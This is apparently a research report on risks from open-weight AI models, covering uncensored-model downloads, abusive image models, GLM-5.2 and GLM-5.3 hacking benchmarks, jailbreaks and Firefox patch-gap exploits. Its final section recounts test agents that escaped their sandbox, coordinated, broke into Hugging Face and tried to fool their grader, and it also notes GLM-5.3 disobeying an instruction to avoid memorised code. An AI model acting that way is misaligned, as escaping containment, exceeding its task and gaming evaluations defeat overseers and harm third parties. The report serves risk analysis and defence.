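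The count has errors in both directions. One of the search words was "roleplay", which also describes models for writing fiction, and the search would miss a model whose makers did not advertise its lack of refusals. The 43 million downloads also do not represent 43 million users, because someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again for each new server.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the uncensored models and five ordinary ones with 50 unsafe requests. The uncensored models complied with 80% of the requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19%. Larger models did not comply more often than smaller ones. Some of the requests were unsafe mainly by the standards of Chinese law, which partly explains why the ordinary models complied as often as they did. The test measured compliance but not the quality of the answers, which may be poor even when a model complies.

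The number of uncensored models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, with jumps after major developers released new models. Growth slowed in 2025, probably because fewer notable new models came out for people to modify. It seems to have continued, since CBS News found a similar number in 2026 with one search term as Sokhansanj had found with 18. However, the two counts may not cover the same kinds of model.

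The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. One account, apparently run by a single person, hosted 1,593 of the models. Most of the large accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams with a routine for converting and posting models. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt the supply considerably by closing the top 20 accounts, at least until other people took over the work.

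More than half of the uploads (53.5%) contain files in a format designed for home computers, but compressed versions, the kind that home users most often need, had only about 10% of the downloads. These figures don't establish whether most people run uncensored models at home, because the most common uncensored model has about 8 billion weights, and a good home computer can run a model of that size without compressing it.

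### How much memory a model needs

To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that do its calculations. In most home computers that means the graphics card, and the best consumer cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes (GB). The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

Many developers publish their models with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the model to a half or a quarter of its size, usually without much loss of quality.

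| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common uncensored size | 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | One good graphics card |
| Larger home model | 35 billion | 4 | 17.5 GB | One good graphics card |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 8 | 744 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | More than one such server |

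A model also needs working memory, mostly to keep track of the text it has read and written so far. For a text of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB, plus 2 GB for other overheads. It assumes that compressed models use slightly more than 4 bits per weight, which is typical in practice. By these estimates, the 35-billion-weight model needs about 28 GB in total, which fits on a 32 GB card but not on a 24 GB one. Working memory can be reduced, however, and The AI Bench, a hobbyist site, says a Qwen model of this size can realistically run on 24 GB.

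Models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that this raises the working memory they need to about 16 GB. A 32 GB graphics card would then have room for a model with only about 25 billion weights, compared with about 40 billion for shorter texts.

GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token, according to Z.AI's page for *GLM-5*. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may use different weights. At 8 bits each, the weights alone would require 24 of the largest consumer graphics cards.

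*GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a compressed 4-bit version, reduces the weights to 368 GB with no measured loss of quality. It ran on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each. That leaves enough working memory for a text of a million tokens, compared with about 500,000 for the 8-bit version. Even the 4-bit version is more than ten times too big for a home graphics card. Home users can keep part of a large model in their computer's ordinary memory or compress it further, but usually lose a good deal of speed or quality.

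### From the frontier to a home computer

A frontier ability takes two steps to reach a home computer. First, someone has to publish an open-weight model that has it, which took four months on average in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Then someone has to produce an equally good model that is small enough to run at home. The time this second step takes could be called the home delay.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long the two steps take together. Its researchers took the best open models that would fit on the top consumer card of the time, compared them with the best models of any kind, and measured how many months separated the two trends. The answer depended on the test:

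- 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning
- 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer

The three short estimates are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI also warns that benchmark tuning is more common in small models, so their real lag may be longer. LM Arena votes also have problems, but they may be closer to what a user would notice. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

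Open-weight models of any size were about 3.5 months behind over roughly the same period. Subtracting this lag from the four estimates leaves a home delay of about three to nine months, though this is only a rough guide because the results come from different tests.

Epoch AI does not seem to have published a newer estimate for home hardware. Its *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject, contained none in late November 2026. The delay may have grown. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already 3.4 months behind the frontier at release, so the total delay would be about 21 months.

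That is one person's forecast, but an enthusiast like Osman, who promotes AI that people run on their own hardware, would be more likely to underestimate the wait than to overestimate it. Osman may also have a stricter standard in mind, since a small model can match a large one on exam questions long before it does so on everything else. The hardware has also become more expensive. The card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025 cost more than $3,800 new in 2026, if The AI Bench is right.

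At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model 12 months behind the frontier can complete tasks only about a tenth as long as those a frontier model can. So defenders have considerably more time to prepare for an amateur with a gaming computer than the usual figure of four to six months suggests.

### Renting a bigger computer

Defenders get this extra time only against people who run models on their own computers. Anyone else can rent a server and run an open-weight model, with or without its safeguards, on the day the weights come out. At $3 per chip per hour, a server with eight H200 chips costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 for a week of continuous use, which is a lot for a bored teenager but very little for a criminal gang.

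A company that rents out servers knows who is paying for them and can cut off a customer it suspects of a crime. But it usually has no reason to read what a customer's model writes, so it does not replace the monitoring that a closed model's developer can do.

People can also use a copy that another company hosts, so they don't have to manage a server. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, and NVIDIA had the model running on its website by July 2 (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA offers it as a trial service under its own terms of use.

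Hosts seldom offer uncensored models. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that gives customers access to models on many companies' servers, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. This is some of the better evidence for the commercial argument. Either few paying customers want such models, or the hosts think the legal risk and bad publicity would cost them more than they could earn.

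The delay before a capable model can run on home hardware does not stop a small group that can rent chips and run its own model on them. Such a group only has to wait for the largest open-weight models to catch up with the leading models. The home-hardware delay matters for people with very little money, and for people who have something to hide and do not trust a company with their data.

### Sexual images of children

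People who use AI to make sexual images of children are in the second group. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), open models are still the "tool of choice" for these offenders. Offenders on dark-web forums advise one another against cloud services, because a company might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. The offenders accept a model several months behind in return for privacy.

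Offenders lose little by doing without a server, because image models tend to be far smaller than the leading language models, and many run on an ordinary home computer. People can also adapt these models at home. On a single dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models that offenders had adapted for abuse, some of them to depict identified victims. One victim whose images offenders have used in this way is now in her twenties and was abused between the ages of three and eight.

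Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of those videos, 65% were in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the analysts saw.

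These totals imply that still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, so video accounted for the whole increase. The IWF (2026) then found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and just over 4,500.

Such counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and much of the material circulates on private devices and encrypted networks. The counts also do not show how much of it came from open models. They are good evidence that the problem is large and that video went from rare to common within a year, but weaker evidence of how fast the total is growing.

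Separate evidence comes from reports by under-18s in the UK, who can ask the IWF to help take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 of these reports included images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of the images met the legal definition of abuse material.

### Sexual images of adults

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. On one sharing site, they found 34,439 models labelled as depicting a celebrity, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. A person could make one with a few photographs and a home computer. At least one of the people labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

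The researchers also examined about 2,000 such models on two sites by hand, and 96% depicted women. Not all of the models were for sexual images. On the first site, about 15% were labeled "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit label, but uploaders had a reason to avoid such labels because the site's rules forbade sexual pictures of real people. Hawkins and colleagues did not test the models by generating images, since that would have meant making deepfakes.

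Sharing sites can enforce a rule when they choose to. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and the first site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for generating child abuse material. Meanwhile, users were adding nearly 2,400 models of celebrities a month.

### Who pays for models without safeguards

The commercial argument provides little reassurance about these harms, because they do not require frontier ability. Offenders already have the tools they need and will still have them if closed models improve.

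Filtering the training data would probably also protect less here than in biology, where the right material for retraining may be hard to find. People who collect child abuse images already have the material, and the IWF often sees them exchanging it for retraining models.

The commercial argument starts from the claim that buyers pay for models that do what they are asked, which is also true of buyers of uncensored models. A model that makes a fake nude on request is aligned in the sense that it follows its user's intent, and some people will pay for that. IWF analysts have seen sellers on the open web advertising AI-generated abuse material and courses in making it.

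Those sellers earn money from images and instruction, though, and the people who adapt the models may earn very little. On the site that Hawkins and colleagues studied, makers of the celebrity models had received about $1,500 in tips altogether, or a hundredth of a cent per download. Some makers may have other income, such as private commissions, but tips on this scale could not pay for training even a mediocre image model.

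People who make uncensored models don't have to pay to train a model from scratch, because the original developers have already done so. Models without safeguards seem to attract much less money than ordinary ones, but a few thousand hobbyists, most of them working for almost nothing, have still produced tens of thousands of these models, which have been downloaded millions of times in total.

The EU and the UK have responded with new laws. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The UK now makes it a crime to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute a model adapted for it, and people who develop one face up to five years in prison, the Free Press Journal reported. The IWF wants companies to test their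 models before release, and in a poll published with its report, 82% of UK adults supported regulation to make AI systems safe by design.

A ban on apps could help a good deal, since many of their users would not know how to run a model themselves. Testing before release could make future models harder to misuse. Neither measure affects the copies that people have already downloaded. The UK offence applies to individuals who adapt or share a model, but the police have to find them first, and these offenders prefer open models because their use is hard to trace.

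## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: hacking ability in models anyone can download

People who make abusive images can manage with old models, but hackers gain more from new ones because a stronger model can find and exploit flaws that a weaker one misses. Outsiders have also measured hacking more thoroughly than any other dangerous ability in open-weight models. Much of the evidence concerns Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, released that August.

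The tests cover finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers never intended, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Defenders can start fixing a flaw as soon as they find it, but attackers can do little with it until they have an exploit.

### American and British tests of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8, three weeks after Z.AI published the weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

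CAISI also compared it with newer closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
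| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets partial credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full exploit, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% does not mean that it built working exploits for a fifth of the flaws.

The models scored about the same on science questions but very differently on hacking and programming. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. This fits the wider evidence that open models do better on public tests than on private ones. Both of CAISI's hacking tests are public, so they may slightly overstate GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

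The UK AI Security Institute gave the models 70 short tasks of its own, each requiring a particular skill such as attacking a website or breaking a code. A data analyst who knew little about security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually took an expert with more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI had also found it comparable to Opus 4.6, so two institutes using largely different tests found the same lag.

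The British institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long task.

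Together the two tests give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

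### Cheap attempts and missing defenders

A run on the simulated network that used all 100 million allowed tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The same run cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even at release.

Lower prices buy more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

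1 − (1 − p)^n.

For $1,000, an attacker could make about 11 full runs with Opus 4.6 or 21 with GLM-5.2. On a task where each model succeeds in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with Opus and 66% with GLM-5.2. Extra attempts don't help if the model can't do some necessary step at all, so they only partly make up for a lack of skill.

They may also be less useful against a real company. In the simulation, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is looking for intruders, no security software blocks it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a real network, twenty failed attempts might well lead someone to shut the attacker out. The UK AI Security Institute's result is therefore weak evidence about whether GLM-5.2 could break into a well-defended bank. It is better evidence about a small business where nobody reads the alerts, although the attacker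 would still have to get into the network first. The easy conditions affect the lag less, because every model faced them.

There is little evidence from real attacks. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. But he also said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware researchers had found in use weren't very good. In August, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That shows attackers were adopting such tools, but not how much the tools added to what they could already do.

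### Why GLM-5.2 refused some requests and not others

CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and when it answered, the jailbreak often made the answer less detailed.

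But it never refused when given ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. The Next Web reported that it did not refuse SaferAI's hacking tasks either, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of them that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts to the stated purpose. The ExploitBench tasks ask for an exploit without stating any intent to do harm, and security researchers routinely build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so the same request could come from a thief or a hired tester. The form of the tasks may matter too, since the 30 malicious requests were single questions and the exploit tasks were long jobs that could run to 300 turns. CAISI changed the purpose and the form together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

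In either case, the refusals are easy to avoid, because an attacker has no reason to state a criminal purpose. The forum users' boasts are therefore consistent with CAISI's finding that public jailbreaks achieved little. CAISI also tested only prompts, not a stripped copy of the model, and it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

Anthropic can put filters around Claude that block exploit-building whatever the stated purpose, but these filters also block honest users. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on leading American models hindered the work.

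CAISI measured the closed models' hacking ability with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who asks Claude Opus 4.7 for an exploit and gets a refusal gains nothing from its greater ability. Unless that person can jailbreak a stronger model, GLM-5.2 may be the best hacking assistant available to them, even though it is months behind. The commercial argument's assumption that the better-behaved model is also more useful is wrong for this task.

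### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company said the delay was to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) connected the delay to Z.AI's warning about how well the model could find and exploit flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

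Z.AI published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but it did for GLM-5.3, and it compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
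| ExploitGym (869 exploit tasks), two hours | 29 solved | 105 solved | 181 solved |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 solved | 130 solved | 247 solved |

The GLM-5.2 scores come from Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, which lists the scores in the last column under Fable 5.

By these figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them, the skill attackers need most. CyberGym may be too easy to separate the best models, since GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2%. The ExploitBench figures look trustworthy because Z.AI's scores are close to those CAISI measured. Z.AI's score is three points higher for GLM-5.2 and almost the same for the open-weight Kimi K3 (32.2% versus 32%).

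A model can succeed on ExploitBench without exploiting the flaw it was given. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the share of successes that used the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% across models. This makes the models' skill harder to compare, but any flaw that works is useful to an attacker.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. In about two months, Z.AI more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score without repeating the most expensive part of its training. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had a model that could be trained to hack much better than it did in tests. Few attackers could match Z.AI's staff, chips and training tasks, but a government might. OpenAI had tried to measure this kind of potential in gpt-oss by training it to hack. But CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 largely as released,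 and the UK institute said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly.

In its model card, Z.AI calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed "faster than we expected". But according to Axios, the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if Z.AI trained the model mainly to find flaws and it became unexpectedly good at exploiting them. In that case, developers who train models for defence would have to expect them to get somewhat better at attack too.

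The two-week delay could do little about any of this. It gave security partners some extra time, but everyone else had to wait only until the end of August. Z.AI had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest models for hacking.

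Z.AI argued that openness would help defenders, many of whom could not get access to Mythos. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This is a real benefit, but Z.AI could have scanned the projects without publishing the weights.

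### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws the testers planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Comparing the altered program with a remembered original makes a planted flaw much easier to spot. High scores on well-known open-source code may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software.

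Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers that way. It is therefore not fully aligned, even in the sense of following its user's intent. This is a problem both for defenders who want to give it access to their systems and for criminals who want it to stick to a plan.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic also found that people could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal ability.

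Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. The developer jyn, who had independently reached a similar conclusion, noted this financial motive in *a year to fix security* but thought Anthropic was right. The ExploitBench result is also somewhat awkward for Anthropic, because a model that anyone can download scored almost as well as one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely.

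### How far behind open models are at hacking

On October 16, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier at hacking. The estimate was based on a version of Epoch's capabilities index that covers only hacking, where GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models.

| Tester | Open model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Various | 6–10 months |
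| UK AI Security Institute, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |

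The last lag runs from April, when Mythos Preview appeared, to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's longer estimate of six or seven months. But Epoch AI's index combines several tests, and a model can match Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws while being worse at other kinds of hacking.

Open models probably caught up somewhat between 2025 and June 2026, since the UK AI Security Institute measured both lags. Epoch AI's longer figure could mean that closed models pulled ahead again in April, or only that Epoch AI uses different tests. Its figure is also longer than the four-month lag it found for general ability in early 2026, so someone who used the general lag to prepare for hacking threats might expect dangerous abilities to spread sooner than they do.

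### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a dangerous ability appearing in closed models and the same ability appearing in open-weight ones. During this window, defenders who can use the closed models have a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally strong model. For hacking, the window has recently lasted about four to seven months.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a defender can do in that time. In early 2026 Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws, which led to fixes for 22 security bugs. Anthropic then gave it early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed another 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports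 that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 31 in April 2025. Only three of the 271 were important enough to get their own entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, so the total overstates the danger to users.

Mozilla is optimistic that AI can remove the advantage attackers have had over defenders. Attackers needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for it, while defenders had to find them all. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can remove the flaws that attackers would have used. In terms of the offence-defence balance, defenders then need fewer resources to offset each unit of attack. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

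Mozilla was unusually well placed to use the window because it had early access to the closed model, engineers who knew the code, and a product that can update itself on most users' computers. A hospital may have none of these. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. jyn thought that AI could find the flaws in time and that the hard part would be deploying the fixes.

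Governments were not much faster. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

The safeguards on closed models also keep some defenders from using the time before open models catch up. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and a small security team that wasn't among them had to use models that might refuse its requests. The release of GLM-5.3 could be that team's first chance to use AI this capable, but attackers got access to it on the same day.

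### Firefox and the patch gap

Even when a defender has used the window well, fixing a flaw can reveal it. Firefox is open source, so a fix often appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this delay, which security specialists call the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people still running the old version.

On October 29, Epoch AI published an experiment on whether an open-weight model could use public security fixes to attack software that lacked them. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 information about a particular Firefox release and access to the public code changes made since. The model had to identify the security fixes and build an attack on the older release without human help. It succeeded on all six releases it tried, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In every case, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer if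 the victim visited a malicious web page.

The six releases came out between September 17 and October 26, and the model took 12 to 48 hours on each, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model found from scratch each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27.

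The six successes are therefore less independent than they appear, since they all relied on the same unpublished flaw. With that flaw gone, the model would have to find another, and nobody has shown how often it could. Its finding the flaw in all six attempts is still worrying, because any criminal group running GLM-5.3 could probably have found it too. Mozilla's searches with stronger models had either missed the flaw or taken place before it existed. But Mozilla could also have found it with GLM-5.3 for about $1,000, which supports its view that cheap searching helps defenders, as long as they keep doing it.

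The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same thing with Chrome and failed. So the result doesn't extend to every browser, although a better model than GLM-5.3 might succeed. However, in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working exploit for $20.40. This took eight hours and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. Such an exploit would endanger people who had not installed the fixes.

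Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, so keeping code secret does not prevent such attacks. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, which left less than five months to prepare for this ability in a model anyone can download.

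The time for which a fix exposes users is roughly

exposure = time until users have the update − time needed to build an exploit.

Firefox had six releases in less than six weeks, so this estimate assumes that a fix takes a week to reach users after it becomes visible. If building an exploit takes between half a day and two days, users are exposed for five to six and a half days. A model that built exploits faster could add at most two days of exposure, while delivering the update within three days would remove four. People who put off restarting their browser are exposed for longer.

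Mozilla had long accepted that it could not eliminate exploits and tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. If there was always another unpublished flaw to find, an attacker spending $1,000 per release, with about one release a week, could keep up with Firefox for roughly $50,000 a year, which is well within the budget of a successful criminal gang.

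Publishing more fixes can temporarily make this problem worse. A browser that fixes 423 security bugs in a month is safer once everyone has the update, but until then its public code contains many more clues for attackers. The preparation window lets defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but it does not help with the patch gap, which reopens with every new fix.

Mozilla responded on the day Epoch AI published its results. An attack on Firefox usually needs one flaw to take over the part of the browser that displays a page and another to escape into the rest of the computer. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to stagger its fixes so that attackers are less likely to get clues about both flaws at once. Mozilla already keeps some tests private until users have the update, because a test that checks for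 a flaw can reveal how to trigger it.

These measures make attacks harder, but delivering updates faster would help more. Firefox is already among the quickest, and according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), it had won an award for fast security fixes two years in a row. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each version of Firefox, whereas makers of routers, medical devices and factory equipment often take months to deliver a fix, and some of their customers never install it.

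## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on closed models broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing company that had a security team. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to attack anyone. The simulated networks on which testers tried out GLM-5.2, by contrast, had no defenders.

The commercial argument depends on the most capable models being aligned and on defenders having better tools than attackers. In this breach, the attackers ran on some of the most capable models in existence, while the defender had to use a weaker one.

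### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the set of exploit-building tasks that Z.AI also used to test GLM-5.3. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and to exploit one particular flaw. Between July 8 and July 13, some of the agents escaped the test environment, contacted one another and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

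*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI without payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 of these joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

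The agents were trying to pass their test. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any model, and many of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the attackers were trying to find out how the test was marked so that they could fool the marker. They assumed the marker would read their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out.

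Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and linked it to the breach the next day. One advantage of closed models is that their developers can see how people use them, but this helps only if they monitor that use. On June 27, OpenAI had received an alert about agents misbehaving in the same kind of test, and its on-call staff had decided they didn't need to stop the run.

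### Refusing harm and doing none

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models involved in the breach were running with "reduced cyber refusals". It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

But those filters exist to stop users from getting help with an attack, and no user had requested this one. The instructions restricted each agent to a single flaw in a single program. Neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained by its developer to comply with every request. So the agents failed to follow their user's intent, and the breach is little evidence of how well they would have refused a criminal.

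It is harder to say whether the agents had harmful aims of their own. Passing a test is a harmless aim, but they were willing to break into another company to achieve it. For this purpose it makes more sense to ask whether they acted harmfully without being asked to, and the evidence is clear that they did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes considered whether it was ethical, but seldom changed course. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

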